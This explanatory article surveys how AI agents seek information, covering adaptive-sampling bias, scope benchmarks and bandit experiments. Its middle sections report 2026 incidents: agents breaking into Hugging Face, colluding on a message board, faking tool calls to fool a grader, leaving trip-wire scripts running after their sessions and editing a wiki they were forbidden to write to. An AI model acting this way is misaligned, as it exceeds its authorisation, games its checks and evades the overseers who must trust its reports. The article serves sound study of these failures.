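# Information-seeking behaviour of AI agents that gather their own data

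## What it means for an AI agent to gather its own data

An AI agent is a program, now usually built around a large language model, that carries out a task by running searches, opening files, querying databases, executing code and reading the results. Each action helps determine what the agent reads next. An AI system with this property is a self-gathering agent. In textbook machine learning, by contrast, people assemble a dataset, an algorithm fits a model to it, and the model's outputs don't affect which example comes next.

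An AI agent seeks information when it acts to get an observation that reduces its uncertainty. Developers want agents to do a good deal of this, since an agent cannot repair a fault it has not found, but some information seeking is unwelcome. In a serious case, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, over several days in July 2026. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines that hack. In a milder case, an office assistant might open a mailbox it does not need to open.

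### The loop and the evidence it produces

An agent that gathers its own data works in a loop. It observes something, updates its beliefs, and chooses an action based on them. The result of that action is its next observation. A model that learns from a fixed dataset only observes and updates its beliefs.

The extra steps matter because choosing filters the evidence. Suppose an agent can consult two sources, A and B, each of which gives a right answer half the time. The agent tries each once and then goes back to whichever did better, or to A if they tied. Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017), in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*, work out this case. Four openings are equally likely:

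| First try of A | First try of B | Third try goes to | A's expected average |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | A | 0.75 |
| right | wrong | A | 0.75 |
| wrong | right | B | 0 |
| wrong | wrong | A | 0.25 |

On average, the agent records a success rate of 0.4375 for A, although A's true rate is 0.5. Had the third try gone to A regardless, the zero in the table would be 0.25 and the average would be 0.5. After a lucky start, the agent tends to return to A, and further tries bring its recorded rate closer to the true one. After an unlucky start, it may switch to B and leave A's low rate uncorrected. If a and b are the true success rates of A and B, the shortfall for A is ½ · a(1 − a) · b. Nie and colleagues also prove that the average for every option comes out too low under a wide class of rules that favour whichever options have done well so far.

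The error can also be upward, though. *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?* (2019) studies bandit problems, the standard model of a learner that chooses repeatedly among options of unknown value. It proves that stopping on a good result, or singling out an option because it looks good, pushes the average up, so the net error can have either sign. *Sharp Characterization of Bias in Post-Bandit Inference* (2026) examines the size of the downward bias for a family of widely used algorithms. An agent doing research on the web may well favour some sources, stop when satisfied, and report the source that looked best, all in the same task.

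### The parts of a language-model agent

Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop". The model's weights are the numbers set by training, and they usually stay the same during a run. The context is the text the model takes as input during that run. Tools are functions the model can call, such as a web search or a command line. Memory consists of notes that outlast the context, often files that the agent writes and later reads back. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines a grader as logic that scores some aspect of the agent's performance. Developers use graders in training and testing, but there may be none in ordinary use. The harness is the conventional software around the model that passes text and tool results back and forth.

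*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how these parts work together in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness assembles a prompt from general instructions, a list of tools, a description of the working directory and the user's request. The model then produces either a final message or a request for a tool call. The harness executes any requested call, appends the output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model. This cycle repeats until the model produces a message with no tool call, which can take hundreds of calls for a single user request. In terms of the loop above, the appended output is the observation, and updating is just the model reading a longer context.

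The context has a maximum length, so the harness has to shorten it on long tasks. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has the model summarise the history, then continues with the summary and the five most recently accessed files. The agent therefore filters its evidence twice, first when it chooses what to read and again when the model chooses how much of it to keep. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (2023) divides an agent's actions into internal ones, which work on memory, and external ones, which interact with the outside world. An agent that rereads its notes may recover information lost from its context, but it gathers no new evidence.

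Developers deliberately build agents to explore. In the design that Anthropic describes, the agent starts with file paths, stored queries and links rather than all the relevant data. It then opens what seems useful, using names, sizes and timestamps as hints. Anthropic says the drawback is that an agent without good guidance can waste its context on dead ends.

"Exploration" also has an older meaning from reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a score for each attempt is used to adjust the agent's weights. There, an agent explores by trying actions whose reward it cannot yet predict, and what it learns carries over to every later run. Gathering information during a run changes the agent's context and perhaps its notes, but not its weights. Unless the agent saves what it finds, it loses the information when the context ends. The two are connected because training can instil a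 habit of looking for information, which then appears even in runs where looking brings no reward. For example, an agent may open twenty files because opening files was rewarded in training.

### Belief, surprise and information gain

In the technical sense, a belief assigns probabilities to possibilities. Suppose an agent is looking for a software fault and considers it equally likely to be in the configuration file or the code. It runs a test that identifies the right location 80% of the time, wherever the fault is, and the test points to the configuration file. Bayes' rule gives the new probability of each hypothesis, which is its prior probability times the probability of the result if the hypothesis is true, divided by the overall probability of the result.

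P(config | result) = (0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.8

Entropy measures how uncertain a belief is. It is the sum of −p · log₂ p over the possibilities, in bits. Natural logarithms give nats instead, and one bit is about 0.69 nats. The 50/50 belief has an entropy of 1 bit and the 80/20 belief about 0.72 bits. Information gain is the expected drop in entropy from the prior to the posterior belief, here about 0.28 bits. Because the test is symmetric, the agent gains the same amount from either result.

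Surprise is the negative logarithm of the probability the agent's model gave to what it observed. Free energy, the central term in the theory of active inference, is an upper bound on surprise. The agent gave the test result a probability of one half, so its surprise was 1 bit, but it learned only 0.28 bits about the fault because the rest was noise in the test. When an agent tosses a coin it knows to be fair, each toss carries 1 bit of surprise and teaches it nothing about the coin. An agent that sought surprise would therefore behave differently from one that sought information.

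Repeating the test yields less information than the first run did. If a second, independent run agrees with the first, the belief rises to about 94%; if it disagrees, the belief falls back to 50% and the agent is more uncertain than before. The probability of agreement is 68%, and the expected gain is about 0.18 bits. Each further check of the same kind yields less information on average, which gives a rough way to tell thorough checking from excessive checking.

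Bayes' rule also avoids the bias that affects the plain average in the two-source example. An agent with a sound prior that updated correctly would not be biased, because its choice of source depended only on results already in the calculation. It would still know little about a source it had abandoned early. Whether language models come close to this kind of updating is an empirical question. They keep no explicit table of probabilities, so researchers have to infer their beliefs from what they write and do.

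### Unintended information seeking

Unintended information seeking is information seeking outside what the developer or user authorised or foresaw, whether or not it helps the task. An agent that reads emails without permission is an example. Deleting emails without permission also oversteps, but it is not information seeking.

The definition is only as precise as the scope it refers to, which people seldom spell out. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) argues that in programming, users rarely list what is off-limits, so the agent has to infer it, and a test that writes the limits into the prompt measures whether the agent can match text. Researchers have therefore had to define the boundaries themselves. Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, define a boundary by the data an agent may access, the tools it may use, the objective it may pursue and how long it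 may persist. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, write a contract for each task that contains the instruction, the criteria for completion and a list of actions outside the assignment.

An agent may gather data that is useful to its task but outside its permitted scope. In one example from Cao and colleagues, an agent has to draft a follow-up email, and the contact record it already has is enough. It also queries private customer history and searches a manager's mailbox, which makes the draft richer. Their benchmark consists of 648 such situations, each designed to have a sufficient permitted route and a tempting forbidden one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded in 92% of runs and crossed a boundary in 57%, most often by seeking data outside its scope. For 86% of the tasks analysed, at least one run by some model succeeded without crossing a boundary,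 so necessity does not explain most crossings. These rates are a poor guide to everyday use, because the researchers planted hints in the tool outputs and kept a task only if at least two of eight trial runs took the forbidden route. They describe the benchmark as a stress test. A human audit of 20 tasks also found the permitted route feasible in only 70% of them.

An agent can gather data that is out of scope and useless to it. Zhang and colleagues describe a run in which the user wanted this quarter's target figure from the agent's workspace. The agent, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash at high reasoning effort, listed running processes and environment variables, searched the home directory outside the workspace, read a private finance file there, and continued until it ran out of steps. At that setting, the model hit the 35-step limit in 22% of its runs, usually without finishing the task. Across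 all models, agents exceeded their authorisation in 19.2% of 6,864 runs, but this figure includes other unauthorised actions, such as posting and deleting, so it is not a rate of information seeking.

Data gathering is *within scope but excessive* when the agent is allowed to use a source but takes more from it than the task requires. *PrivacyPeek* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that needs two laboratory values from a patient's record and requests every field, although the same tool accepts a request for just those two. The surplus counts as unintended because nobody foresaw or wanted it, even if the access rights covered it. The label is debatable because *PrivacyPeek* equates scope with the minimum the task requires, which puts any excess out of scope. If scope means permission, as it does in most workplaces, excessive gathering is a separate category, and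 access controls will not catch it.

*PrivacyPeek* tested ten models and found that they acquired out-of-scope data in between 7% and 52% of cases. These figures count all seven behaviours the paper covers, including over-broad requests. Models that completed more tasks tended to over-collect more, but GPT-5.1 had the second-highest completion rate and over-collected in only 21% of cases, which suggests that over-collection is not simply a consequence of competence.

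An agent that is unsure what it is authorised to do can also ask the user, which is itself a form of information seeking. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, agents that consulted the user before finishing exceeded their authorisation 14.0% of the time, compared with 21.6% for the rest. This is a correlation, and agents that ask may also be more careful in other ways.

### Data theft, reward hacking and ordinary research

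Data theft means moving data to a person or place with no right to it, whereas information seeking can end once the agent has read the data. A borderline case in *PrivacyPeek* is an agent that fetches one vital sign and receives the patient's national ID and home address along with it. No data has left the system, but the ID is now in the agent's context. When Zhang and colleagues disabled the agents' tools and asked them a follow-up question, the agents disclosed the sensitive item in 17% to 58% of cases, depending on the model. Some of these disclosures came without any detected over-collection beforehand. If the person asking has no right to the record, the agent has leaked it, even though it didn't set out to steal it.

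Reward hacking means raising the grader's score without doing the work that the score stands for. *MISR* (Fronsdal and Lindner, 2024), a set of tests of how agents reason about themselves, includes a borderline case. The agent has to solve arithmetic problems as quickly as possible, and its environment contains a configuration file that controls its response time. Finding and reading the file is information seeking. Editing it is a further act, which counts as reward hacking only if the developer does not accept speed gained in this way. The researchers put the file there to see whether the agent would use it, but the same edit would be less acceptable in a speed trial at work.

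Ordinary research is harder to separate from unintended information seeking, because a research agent is supposed to read widely. The distinction therefore has to depend on permission and expectation rather than breadth. In one task from Zhang and colleagues, a user lets the agent diagnose a compilation error and consult a forum, but not post through the user's account. The agent publishes sensitive code in a forum reply and then reports the correct fix. Reading the forum is ordinary research. Posting can be research too, if its purpose is to get an answer, and a human programmer might have posted without hesitating. But the user had not authorised this reply, and if it was not a means of learning anything, it was not information seeking either.

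### What "wants to know" means

The statement that an agent "wants to know" something is best read as a description of its behaviour. An agent wants to know a fact if it picks actions that would reveal the fact, spends time or steps on them, tries another method when one is blocked, and stops once it has the answer. This doesn't imply that the agent experiences curiosity or anything else. Fronsdal and Lindner similarly use the word "self" to cover an agent's code, configuration and surroundings, without requiring self-awareness.

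Their tests also include a category called knowledge seeking. In one version, the agent receives questions about a computer environment and searches for the answers; in the other, it explores first and gets the questions afterwards. Both measure an agent's ability to find information when told to. They don't measure whether it looks for information unprompted, which a single transcript rarely settles either. The Gemini run that ended in a private finance file may have been a misdirected search for the target figure, or it may have reflected a habit of opening files that would have continued even after the agent found the figure. To distinguish between these explanations, a researcher could repeat the run with the figure already in the prompt and see whether the agent still goes through the home directory.

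## What agents were seen looking for in 2026

An agent's actions alone seldom reveal why it opened a file. For the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, investigators could also read the agents' chains of thought, the text a model writes before it acts. Two staff from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days on OpenAI's premises. They had about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the messages the agents had sent one another. OpenAI did not pay for the work but gave the investigators free use of its models, worth roughly $400,000.

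### Tasks with no solution

The agents were taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. In each of its 898 tasks, an agent is given a program with a known flaw and has to use it to break in. As proof, the agent must return a "flag", a piece of data stored where only an intruder should be able to reach it. The instructions restricted the agent to the specified flaw and said that any other approach would fail. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone and without internet access.

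In many of the tasks, the specified flaw can't be exploited. According to METR, ExploitGym's creators did not intend this and estimate that it affects 30–40% of the tasks. OpenAI's August 2026 technical report on the incident identified 198 tasks (22%) that none of its models had ever solved. If the creators' estimate is right, models must have passed some of the faulty tasks without using the specified flaw. OpenAI's grader would have accepted those solutions because it did not check how an agent got its flag.

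Those 198 tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one that some model had solved.

The discussion began on the evening of 8 July. An agent that had judged its task impossible discovered that it could leave messages on an internal server that agents used to install software, and it posted a request for ideas. Other agents found the message and replied. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages, and by 13 July about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Of the agents that later joined the attack, about 95% ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained for persistence, among other things, and did not plan to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, with its cybersecurity filters switched off.

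### The grader the agents imagined

Within hours, the agents had worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags, so they could produce the right flag for any task without breaking into anything, but many held it back. Agents had read the published ExploitGym paper, which describes a check on whether the agent used the specified flaw. They concluded that a model would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had got its flag another way. OpenAI had left that check out, so an agent could have passed by submitting the flag it already had. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the further work did not improve scores.

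The belief was a reasonable interpretation of the paper, and it lasted because the agents had no easy way to test it. An agent could test it directly by submitting an answer, but that ended the run, and the agent never learned the result.

Some agents partly got round this by leaving scripts running that would report to the message board what the grader did after the agents had shut down. METR calls these scripts trip-wires and counted 351 such messages. An agent that set one up gained nothing, since it would be gone before the report arrived, and a faulty script could make it fail the task. One agent deleted its script minutes before submitting because it judged the risk too high. Coordinating agents therefore looked for volunteers with little of their budget left. On 11 July, one trip-wire revealed the start of the command that launched the grader. Agents still held the mistaken belief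 and kept working on ways to fool a reader of transcripts.

The belief also led agents to avoid information. An agent that had seen its flag through the shortcut counted as "poisoned", because the imagined reader would find the flag too early in its transcript. Agents sometimes warned newcomers not to look at their flags. At least 20% of the agents METR studied showed clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, and about 7% managed to fake some tool calls, in what appeared to be small tests. Agents that gave a reason for altering transcripts said they wanted to fool the automated grader rather than people.

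Agents also investigated why the virtual computers they were running on occasionally crashed and restarted. The agents hoped that a restart might load an easier version of the target program or wipe part of a transcript. They first suspected a shortage of memory, but dropped that explanation after other agents reported restarts when memory was still available. One agent volunteered to trigger a crash and never came back. Another predicted the next wave of restarts from very little data and was wrong. A third built a logging system to distinguish between several explanations. METR's impression is that the system worked, although its findings were minor.

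### What they wanted from Hugging Face

On 9 July, the agent that had started the message board noticed a restricted dataset on Hugging Face containing another model's attempts at a similar test, and asked whether anyone had login credentials. Agents made ordinary access requests where they could, and owners granted a few. From 11 July, about 700 agents took part in breaking into Hugging Face's production systems and copying some private data.

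To find out why agents joined, METR had an AI model read the chains of thought of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and label their reasons. An agent could have several reasons.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the grader, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
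| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

When the model had to assign each agent one main reason, it chose the grader for about 60% of agents and solutions or other agents' attempts for about 30%. METR concludes that the attack was mainly a search for clues about the grader.

OpenAI's technical report instead describes agents that tried to cheat by finding solutions online. The two accounts overlap, since a record of another agent's attempt might contain a solution and also show how the grader had treated it. But an agent that wanted only the right flag would have had no reason to continue after finding it, and OpenAI itself reports that many agents were still attacking Hugging Face days after they had found theirs. An agent might still have wanted a working break-in through the specified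 flaw, to satisfy the imagined reader. However, many agents were already confident that no such break-in existed, and METR's account fits them better.

METR found that agents often had no clear idea how the attack would help them and simply hoped to find something interesting, which neither account covers. The agent that became a leading coordinator reasoned that the logs might contain "novel exploration" even if all earlier attempts at its task had failed, and that it had plenty of budget left. This is close to the habit of looking for its own sake described in the previous section, although here too the agent named a possible use for what it might find.

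Another coordinator had a more definite question. It told other agents to find out whether Hugging Face's systems were connected to the programs it was supposed to attack. They found no connection, and the coordinator then seemed to drop the question. An agent that sought the information for a purpose would do the same, but the transcript ends soon afterwards, so the coordinator may just have run out of budget.

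Agents also followed one another, so the 700 agents did not all decide independently to look for information. On the morning of 11 July, participation among agents on the message board rose from about 20% to over 90% after one of them showed that private files were accessible. OpenAI also describes an agent that stopped because its instructions did not cover Hugging Face. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent took this as authorisation to continue.

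Most of the agents could tell that they were outside their task. One wrote that the user had authorised only "target server, not HF [Hugging Face] infra". Another noted that the attack was out of scope, but said it was continuing because the task was impossible and its peers were doing it. A few agents refused to take part. When one asked the board's permission to email a dataset's owner from a compromised account, another vetoed the idea as social engineering. METR searched all the transcripts and found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none of them did.

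### How good the evidence on motives is

The transcripts were too long for three people to read. Many ran to millions of tokens (the fragments of words that a language model processes), so METR delegated most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. One agent overlooked a large part of the data, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. The agents doing the reading also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about, which could make its reasons sound better than they were. GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the incident, and METR could not rule out that it misled them on purpose, though they saw no sign of this.

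The table of motives is weaker evidence than most of METR's other findings because the investigators had no time to check the labels closely. The sample also includes agents that joined during the busiest hour, when they could already read on the message board why others thought the attack worthwhile, so some may have repeated a reason they had read there. The chains of thought of the few agents that moved first are clearer and better evidence of what started the search. They show that the first agent to ask for credentials wanted to see a dataset of earlier attempts.

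METR believe they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board. OpenAI limited METR to thirty verbatim excerpts from the chains of thought and could remove anything non-public, although METR say OpenAI withheld nothing important to their conclusions. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, probably because something external shut them down. Nobody knows what they would have submitted or whether they would have kept searching.

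### Agents that tried to learn their next questions

A milder case from May and June 2026 was discovered because the agents left their messages on public websites. Researchers outside OpenAI found about 18,000 posts, most of them on a little-used German-language wiki, by AI agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. Nearly all the edits came from Microsoft's cloud service, which OpenAI uses, and the researchers also found visits from OpenAI's own network shortly before the posting stopped on 22 June. They regard this as strong evidence that OpenAI was running the agents, but they could not tell whether it was training or testing them.

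The task can be reconstructed only from what the agents wrote. Each agent had to search the web for the answers to a series of questions, usually five. It had plenty of time for the first question, followed by a long break and then a very short window for each later question. In one example the break lasted 43.5 minutes and the window 65 seconds. During the break, the agent did not know what the next question would be. It could read the internet but was not supposed to write to it.

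The agents were looking for the next question. In the example, an agent that learned it at the start of the break would have had about forty times as long to find the answer. Many agents received questions that others had already answered, so a post from an agent further along could contain both the question and the answer. From 16 June they asked one another for answers, pooled results and shared ways around their restrictions, and they made about 13,000 edits in a week.

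The agents were allowed to read the public wiki, and the developer may have wanted them to gather material during the break. They were forbidden to write to it, but they did, and their posts gave later agents something useful to read. Their motives are easier to infer here than in the Hugging Face case, because the reward for knowing the next question is obvious. But no chains of thought are public, so the agents' reasons for posting are unknown, including why an agent near the end of its own series would help the others.

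OpenAI has described similar behaviour without connecting it to this wiki. In an invented example that OpenAI calls highly representative, an agent hides a message in a web address, offering the answer to one test question and asking for the answer to another.

### The UK AI Security Institute's runs

Other developers' models have also left their assigned scope. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran two cybersecurity challenges in late July 2026. It gave the agents access to the open internet and disabled some safety filters, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. The agents took 19 unsanctioned actions across 122 attempts, according to the institute's technical paper (quoted in Willison, 2026). Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that the attempts involved seven models and that the 19 actions came from ten runs. Anthropic's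 Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

These figures are often a poor guide to information seeking. In the most serious sequence, an agent running on Mythos 5 invented online identities and tried to get the maintainer of a real software project to accept malicious code, but the maintainer refused. The agent was trying to change something rather than find something out, even if it hoped the change would later help it solve the challenge. About 8% of runs (ten of 122) included an unsanctioned action of any kind, under test conditions that AISI concedes partly enabled the behaviour, as Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* reports.

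### The explanation from training

OpenAI attributes the Hugging Face incident to training that had rewarded persistence. Large training runs contain some broken tasks, in which a tool is missing or a file is out of reach. An agent that gives up gets no reward, but one that searches its surroundings widely may find a workaround and be rewarded if the grader checks only the result. Training then makes wide searching more likely on later tasks, including those where the developer would want the agent to stop.

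OpenAI gives two examples from training. In one, an agent had to publish a post with a specified time on a practice social media site, but the site had no way to set the time. The agent explored its environment broadly, discovered that its browser had more privileges than OpenAI had intended, and used them to change the time. In the other, an agent had to recreate a piece of software by sending it inputs and observing the outputs. It found a way to reach the original program and copied it into its answer. OpenAI reports that training rewarded the copied answer and also rewarded the model in cases like the social media task.

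Earlier runs show how such searches begin. On 8 May, an agent in training had to fill in a spreadsheet from online documents but had no internet access, and it kept trying to find a way to reach them, without success. On 12 May, another agent could not get a protein database file it needed and left a note asking any other agent to upload it. The next day, a third agent, which needed the same file and had internet access, looked for it on Hugging Face because it reasoned that the exercise might have come from there. All three wanted a specific item that their task required and OpenAI had failed to supply. It is unclear from the runs whether that kind of searching earned a reward.

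OpenAI used AI monitors to review past training and found that agents probed their environment outside the permitted bounds increasingly often during part of a training run that contributed to the internal model. Serious cases of unauthorised communication, such as passing data to other agents, also rose. Both increases would be expected if the explanation is right. But agents also become more capable during training, and a more capable agent will find more ways out even if it is no more inclined to look for them. To separate the effect of the broken tasks from that of growing capability, a developer could train a second model the same way but without those tasks.

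OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to join the message board if they had a larger allowance for reasoning. That is weaker support than it may seem. Suppose an agent has a constant chance p of stumbling on the board at each step. After n steps, its chance of having found it is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is one in a thousand, the probability is about 10% after 100 steps and 63% after 1,000. Longer runs would therefore lead to more participation even if persistence did not change what the agent did at each step. In this calculation, persistence matters only because it increases the number of steps, n.

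The internal model may have learned not only to persist but also to look specifically for message boards and internet access, since an earlier message board and unintended internet access were available during its training. OpenAI had also trained models to work with other agents through an official tool, and it believes they carried the habit over to settings where the tool was switched off. METR did not investigate how the behaviour arose in training, so all the direct evidence for OpenAI's explanation comes from OpenAI.

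Training alone did not determine how the agents behaved in every setting. After the incident, OpenAI built a test to measure how often a model compromises infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the harness and general instructions that OpenAI uses in its products. OpenAI changed the harness and instructions together, so the result does not show which mattered more. But it suggests that the same model can search far more widely under minimal instructions than in ordinary use.

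### Reported failures and the missing base rate

All these cases became known because something went wrong, and in at least two of them the developers or testers had switched off protections that customers' agents normally have. These cases show that agents do seek information outside their scope, but they can't be used to estimate how often.

Even the Hugging Face incident, which involved many agents, gives no usable rate. OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, but the exact number is not public. If it was as low as 10,000, about 12% used the message board, and the true share was probably smaller. The figure of over 90% for agents that joined the attack covers only those that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began. OpenAI also selected most of the transcripts it gave METR by searching for traces of the board. This was sensible for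 investigating the attack, but it left out agents that never found the board.

AISI's 122 runs provide a total for calculating a rate, but they cover only two challenges and count several kinds of action. The Next Web's *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab* notes that AISI had recently found cheating in every frontier model it tested for this behaviour. That finding gives some indication of how many models cheat at least once, but little of how often any of them cheats during routine work.

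Selection can also hide cases, because an agent that reads one more file than it should causes no outage and sets off no alarm. Even the conspicuous behaviour at OpenAI went largely unrecognised for weeks. In late May, a team noticed agents using a message board. In late June, response staff traced suspicious network activity to an ExploitGym run but advised that it need not be stopped. OpenAI did not connect its agents to the Hugging Face attack until 20 July, a week after the attack had ended.

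## What controlled experiments show about how language-model agents explore

The incidents of 2026 give no rates or comparison group. Experimenters can supply both, because they decide what an agent can reach and know what it needed to find. In these experiments, agents often stop exploring early when they have something that works, but some keep searching when there is nothing to find.

### Bandit tasks

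In a bandit task, an agent sees only the payoff of the option it picks, so it has to try unfamiliar options to find the best one. *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 on a version with five buttons. One button paid out 60% of the time and each of the others 40%. Most experiments lasted 100 rounds.

The usual failure was to abandon the best button for good. In a longer test of 500 rounds with the plainest prompt, GPT-4 did so in over 60% of 20 repetitions. A greedy rule, which always picks the option with the best average so far, fails in the same way. Suppose it tries each button once, the best button pays nothing, and at least one other button pays. The best button's average stays at zero, the other's can never fall to zero, and the rule never goes back. The probability of this opening is

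0.4 × (1 − 0.6⁴) ≈ 0.35

A greedy agent therefore loses the best option at least a third of the time, however long it plays.

Only GPT-4 explored well, and only when given a hint to explore, a request to reason step by step, and a summary of each button's average computed by the researchers' software. It failed without the summary. The main weakness is that most set-ups were repeated only 10 or 20 times, so the researchers could not compare total payoffs reliably and had to rely on signs of early abandonment.

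Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, looked for the cause in three sizes of Google's Gemma 2. With ten options and 50 rounds, the two larger models tried 6.5 options on average and added few after the tenth round. The researchers also asked the largest model to work through UCB, a standard algorithm that adds a bonus to each option's average, larger for options the agent has seldom tried. The model correctly identified the option with the highest total in 87% of cases. When it did, it picked that option only 21% of the time and the best option it had already tried 58% of the time, so not knowing how to explore can't be the whole explanation. The model came close to UCB's performance when the software made it try every option once at the start. These are small models, though, and the researchers concede that 50 rounds are too few for their 20-option version.

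The names of the options also affect how well models explore. Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026), in *Semantic Bandits*, gave three models a choice of three options. In the simplest version, the options always gave rewards of 75, 50 and 25, so trying each one once is enough to find the best. When the options had random strings for names, Qwen3-32B and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite did about as well as the UCB algorithm. The researchers then presented the options as fields to farm, naming the best one "Arid Desert" and the worst "Productive Grassland". OLMo 3.1 32B's loss was 97% of the maximum possible, Qwen's was 28%, and Gemini's was 15%, which is no more than UCB loses. But misleading names in a clothing task raised Gemini's loss to 56%.

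Austin and colleagues also found that models explore much more after a negative payoff than after an equivalent positive one. This is odd in a bandit task, because an option with a payoff of −25 may still be the best available. It suggests that models switch options when a result looks like failure, which is relevant to how agents behave when they are stuck. The study's main experiments used only ten repetitions per condition, and it tested no leading models.

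### Larger searches and newer models

Stronger models also commit early when the search space is larger. *Failing to Explore* (JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could find the highest point of a hidden curve that had many moderate hills and one tall, narrow peak. With 48 queries, GPT-5 reached 72% of the maximum. A simple program that spread most of its queries across the whole range and used the rest near the best point it had found reached 97%. Splitting the same number of queries among several independent runs and keeping the best result improved the models' scores, although the researchers prove that this cannot help an agent that already searches optimally. But they deliberately designed the tasks so that committing early would lead to low scores, and they ran GPT-5 without its reasoning mode.

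A fairer test would also reward an agent for checking what it has found. *Explore or Confirm?* (Karim and Keon, 2026) describes a simulated laboratory in which an agent has 60 measurements to find the best of 160,000 protein variants. Each measurement is noisy, so the agent may use one to recheck an old variant instead of testing a new one. Most variants don't work, and the software rejects requests to measure them. The table gives results for artificial data and for real data on a protein called GB1. The researchers scrambled the labels in the real data so that no model could answer from memory. The best variant has a value of 8.76 in both datasets.

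| | Repeats, artificial data | Value of final pick | Repeats, GB1 | Value of final pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 75% | 7.62 | 63% | 4.78 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94% | 7.70 | 92% | 1.12 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 91% | 7.76 | 96% | 0.84 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 44% | 7.67 | 19% | 6.36 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% | 7.69 | 11% | 4.90 |
| Simple scripted rule | 24% | 7.87 | 1% | 6.09 |

Three models used most of their measurements to repeat earlier ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro repeated too few measurements on the artificial data, where it based its final pick on a single reading in 78% of runs.

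Karim and Keon tested three explanations for the repeats. They gave the models a running summary, in case the models were losing track of their results, and a description of how the values were arranged, in case they didn't know where to look. Neither changed the share of repeats by more than five percentage points. A list of ten untried variants cut it sharply, which means the repeats looked like thorough checking but came largely from a shortage of new variants to try. On GB1, the list also raised the value of the final picks of Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 by more than three units.

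The three models kept repeating measurements even when the researchers removed the noise. These repeats had an information gain of zero because a measurement without noise gives the same reading each time. The study has two main limits. The agents had no tools and no memory beyond the record in their prompt, and the researchers chose the scripted rule's number of repeats after seeing which worked best, an advantage the models did not have.

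### Exploring a computer when told to

A real agent has to work out what there is to look at, whereas a bandit task gives it a fixed set of options. The knowledge-seeking tests in MISR, from December 2024, are closer to real conditions. In the version that Fronsdal and Lindner call undirected exploration, the agent explores before it sees the questions, so it has to judge what might be worth knowing. The models tested included Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, with ten attempts per task.

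Across MISR, scores fell as the researchers removed hints, and no model passed the hardest versions in any of ten attempts. Carefully written instructions improved performance by 5–20%, depending on the task, so scores partly reflect the prompt. The tests measure ability, so an agent with no inclination to look around could score well, and an inquisitive but disorganised one could score badly. A test of inclination would not mention any questions and would count what the agent read anyway.

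### Searching the web

Search agents can gather too much information by continuing to search after it has stopped helping. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) introduced a test of 1,188 questions, about half of them unanswerable, such as who won the 2030 World Cup, and compared nine models with and without a search tool. Search raised the average share of correct answers to answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%. On unanswerable questions, it lowered the average rate at which models declined to answer from 54.7% to 47.7%.

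More than half of that fall comes from one small model, Hermes 3 3B, whose rate dropped from 60.8% to 27.5%. The other eight models' rates fell by about 2.5 percentage points on average, so the harm to a typical model is modest.

The evidence of wasted effort is stronger. When the researchers let OpenAI's o4-mini make up to 19 searches, its accuracy on answerable questions levelled off after about seven, while the resources used per correct response kept rising. Raising the model's reasoning effort from low to high nearly tripled resource use per correct response and left overall accuracy at about 60%. This measure combines searches with the text the model reads and writes, so some of the increase may come from longer reasoning. An agent may also need a search or two to discover that a question has no answer, so only the later searches are clearly excessive.

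### Asking the user

Sometimes only the user has the information an agent needs. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) tested three models in 100 sessions each on office tasks with incomplete instructions and gave them a tool for asking the user questions. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, and Gemini 3 Flash in none. In the sessions with questions, the first came on average 43% of the way through for GPT-5.2 and 50% for Claude, when the model might already have acted on a guess.

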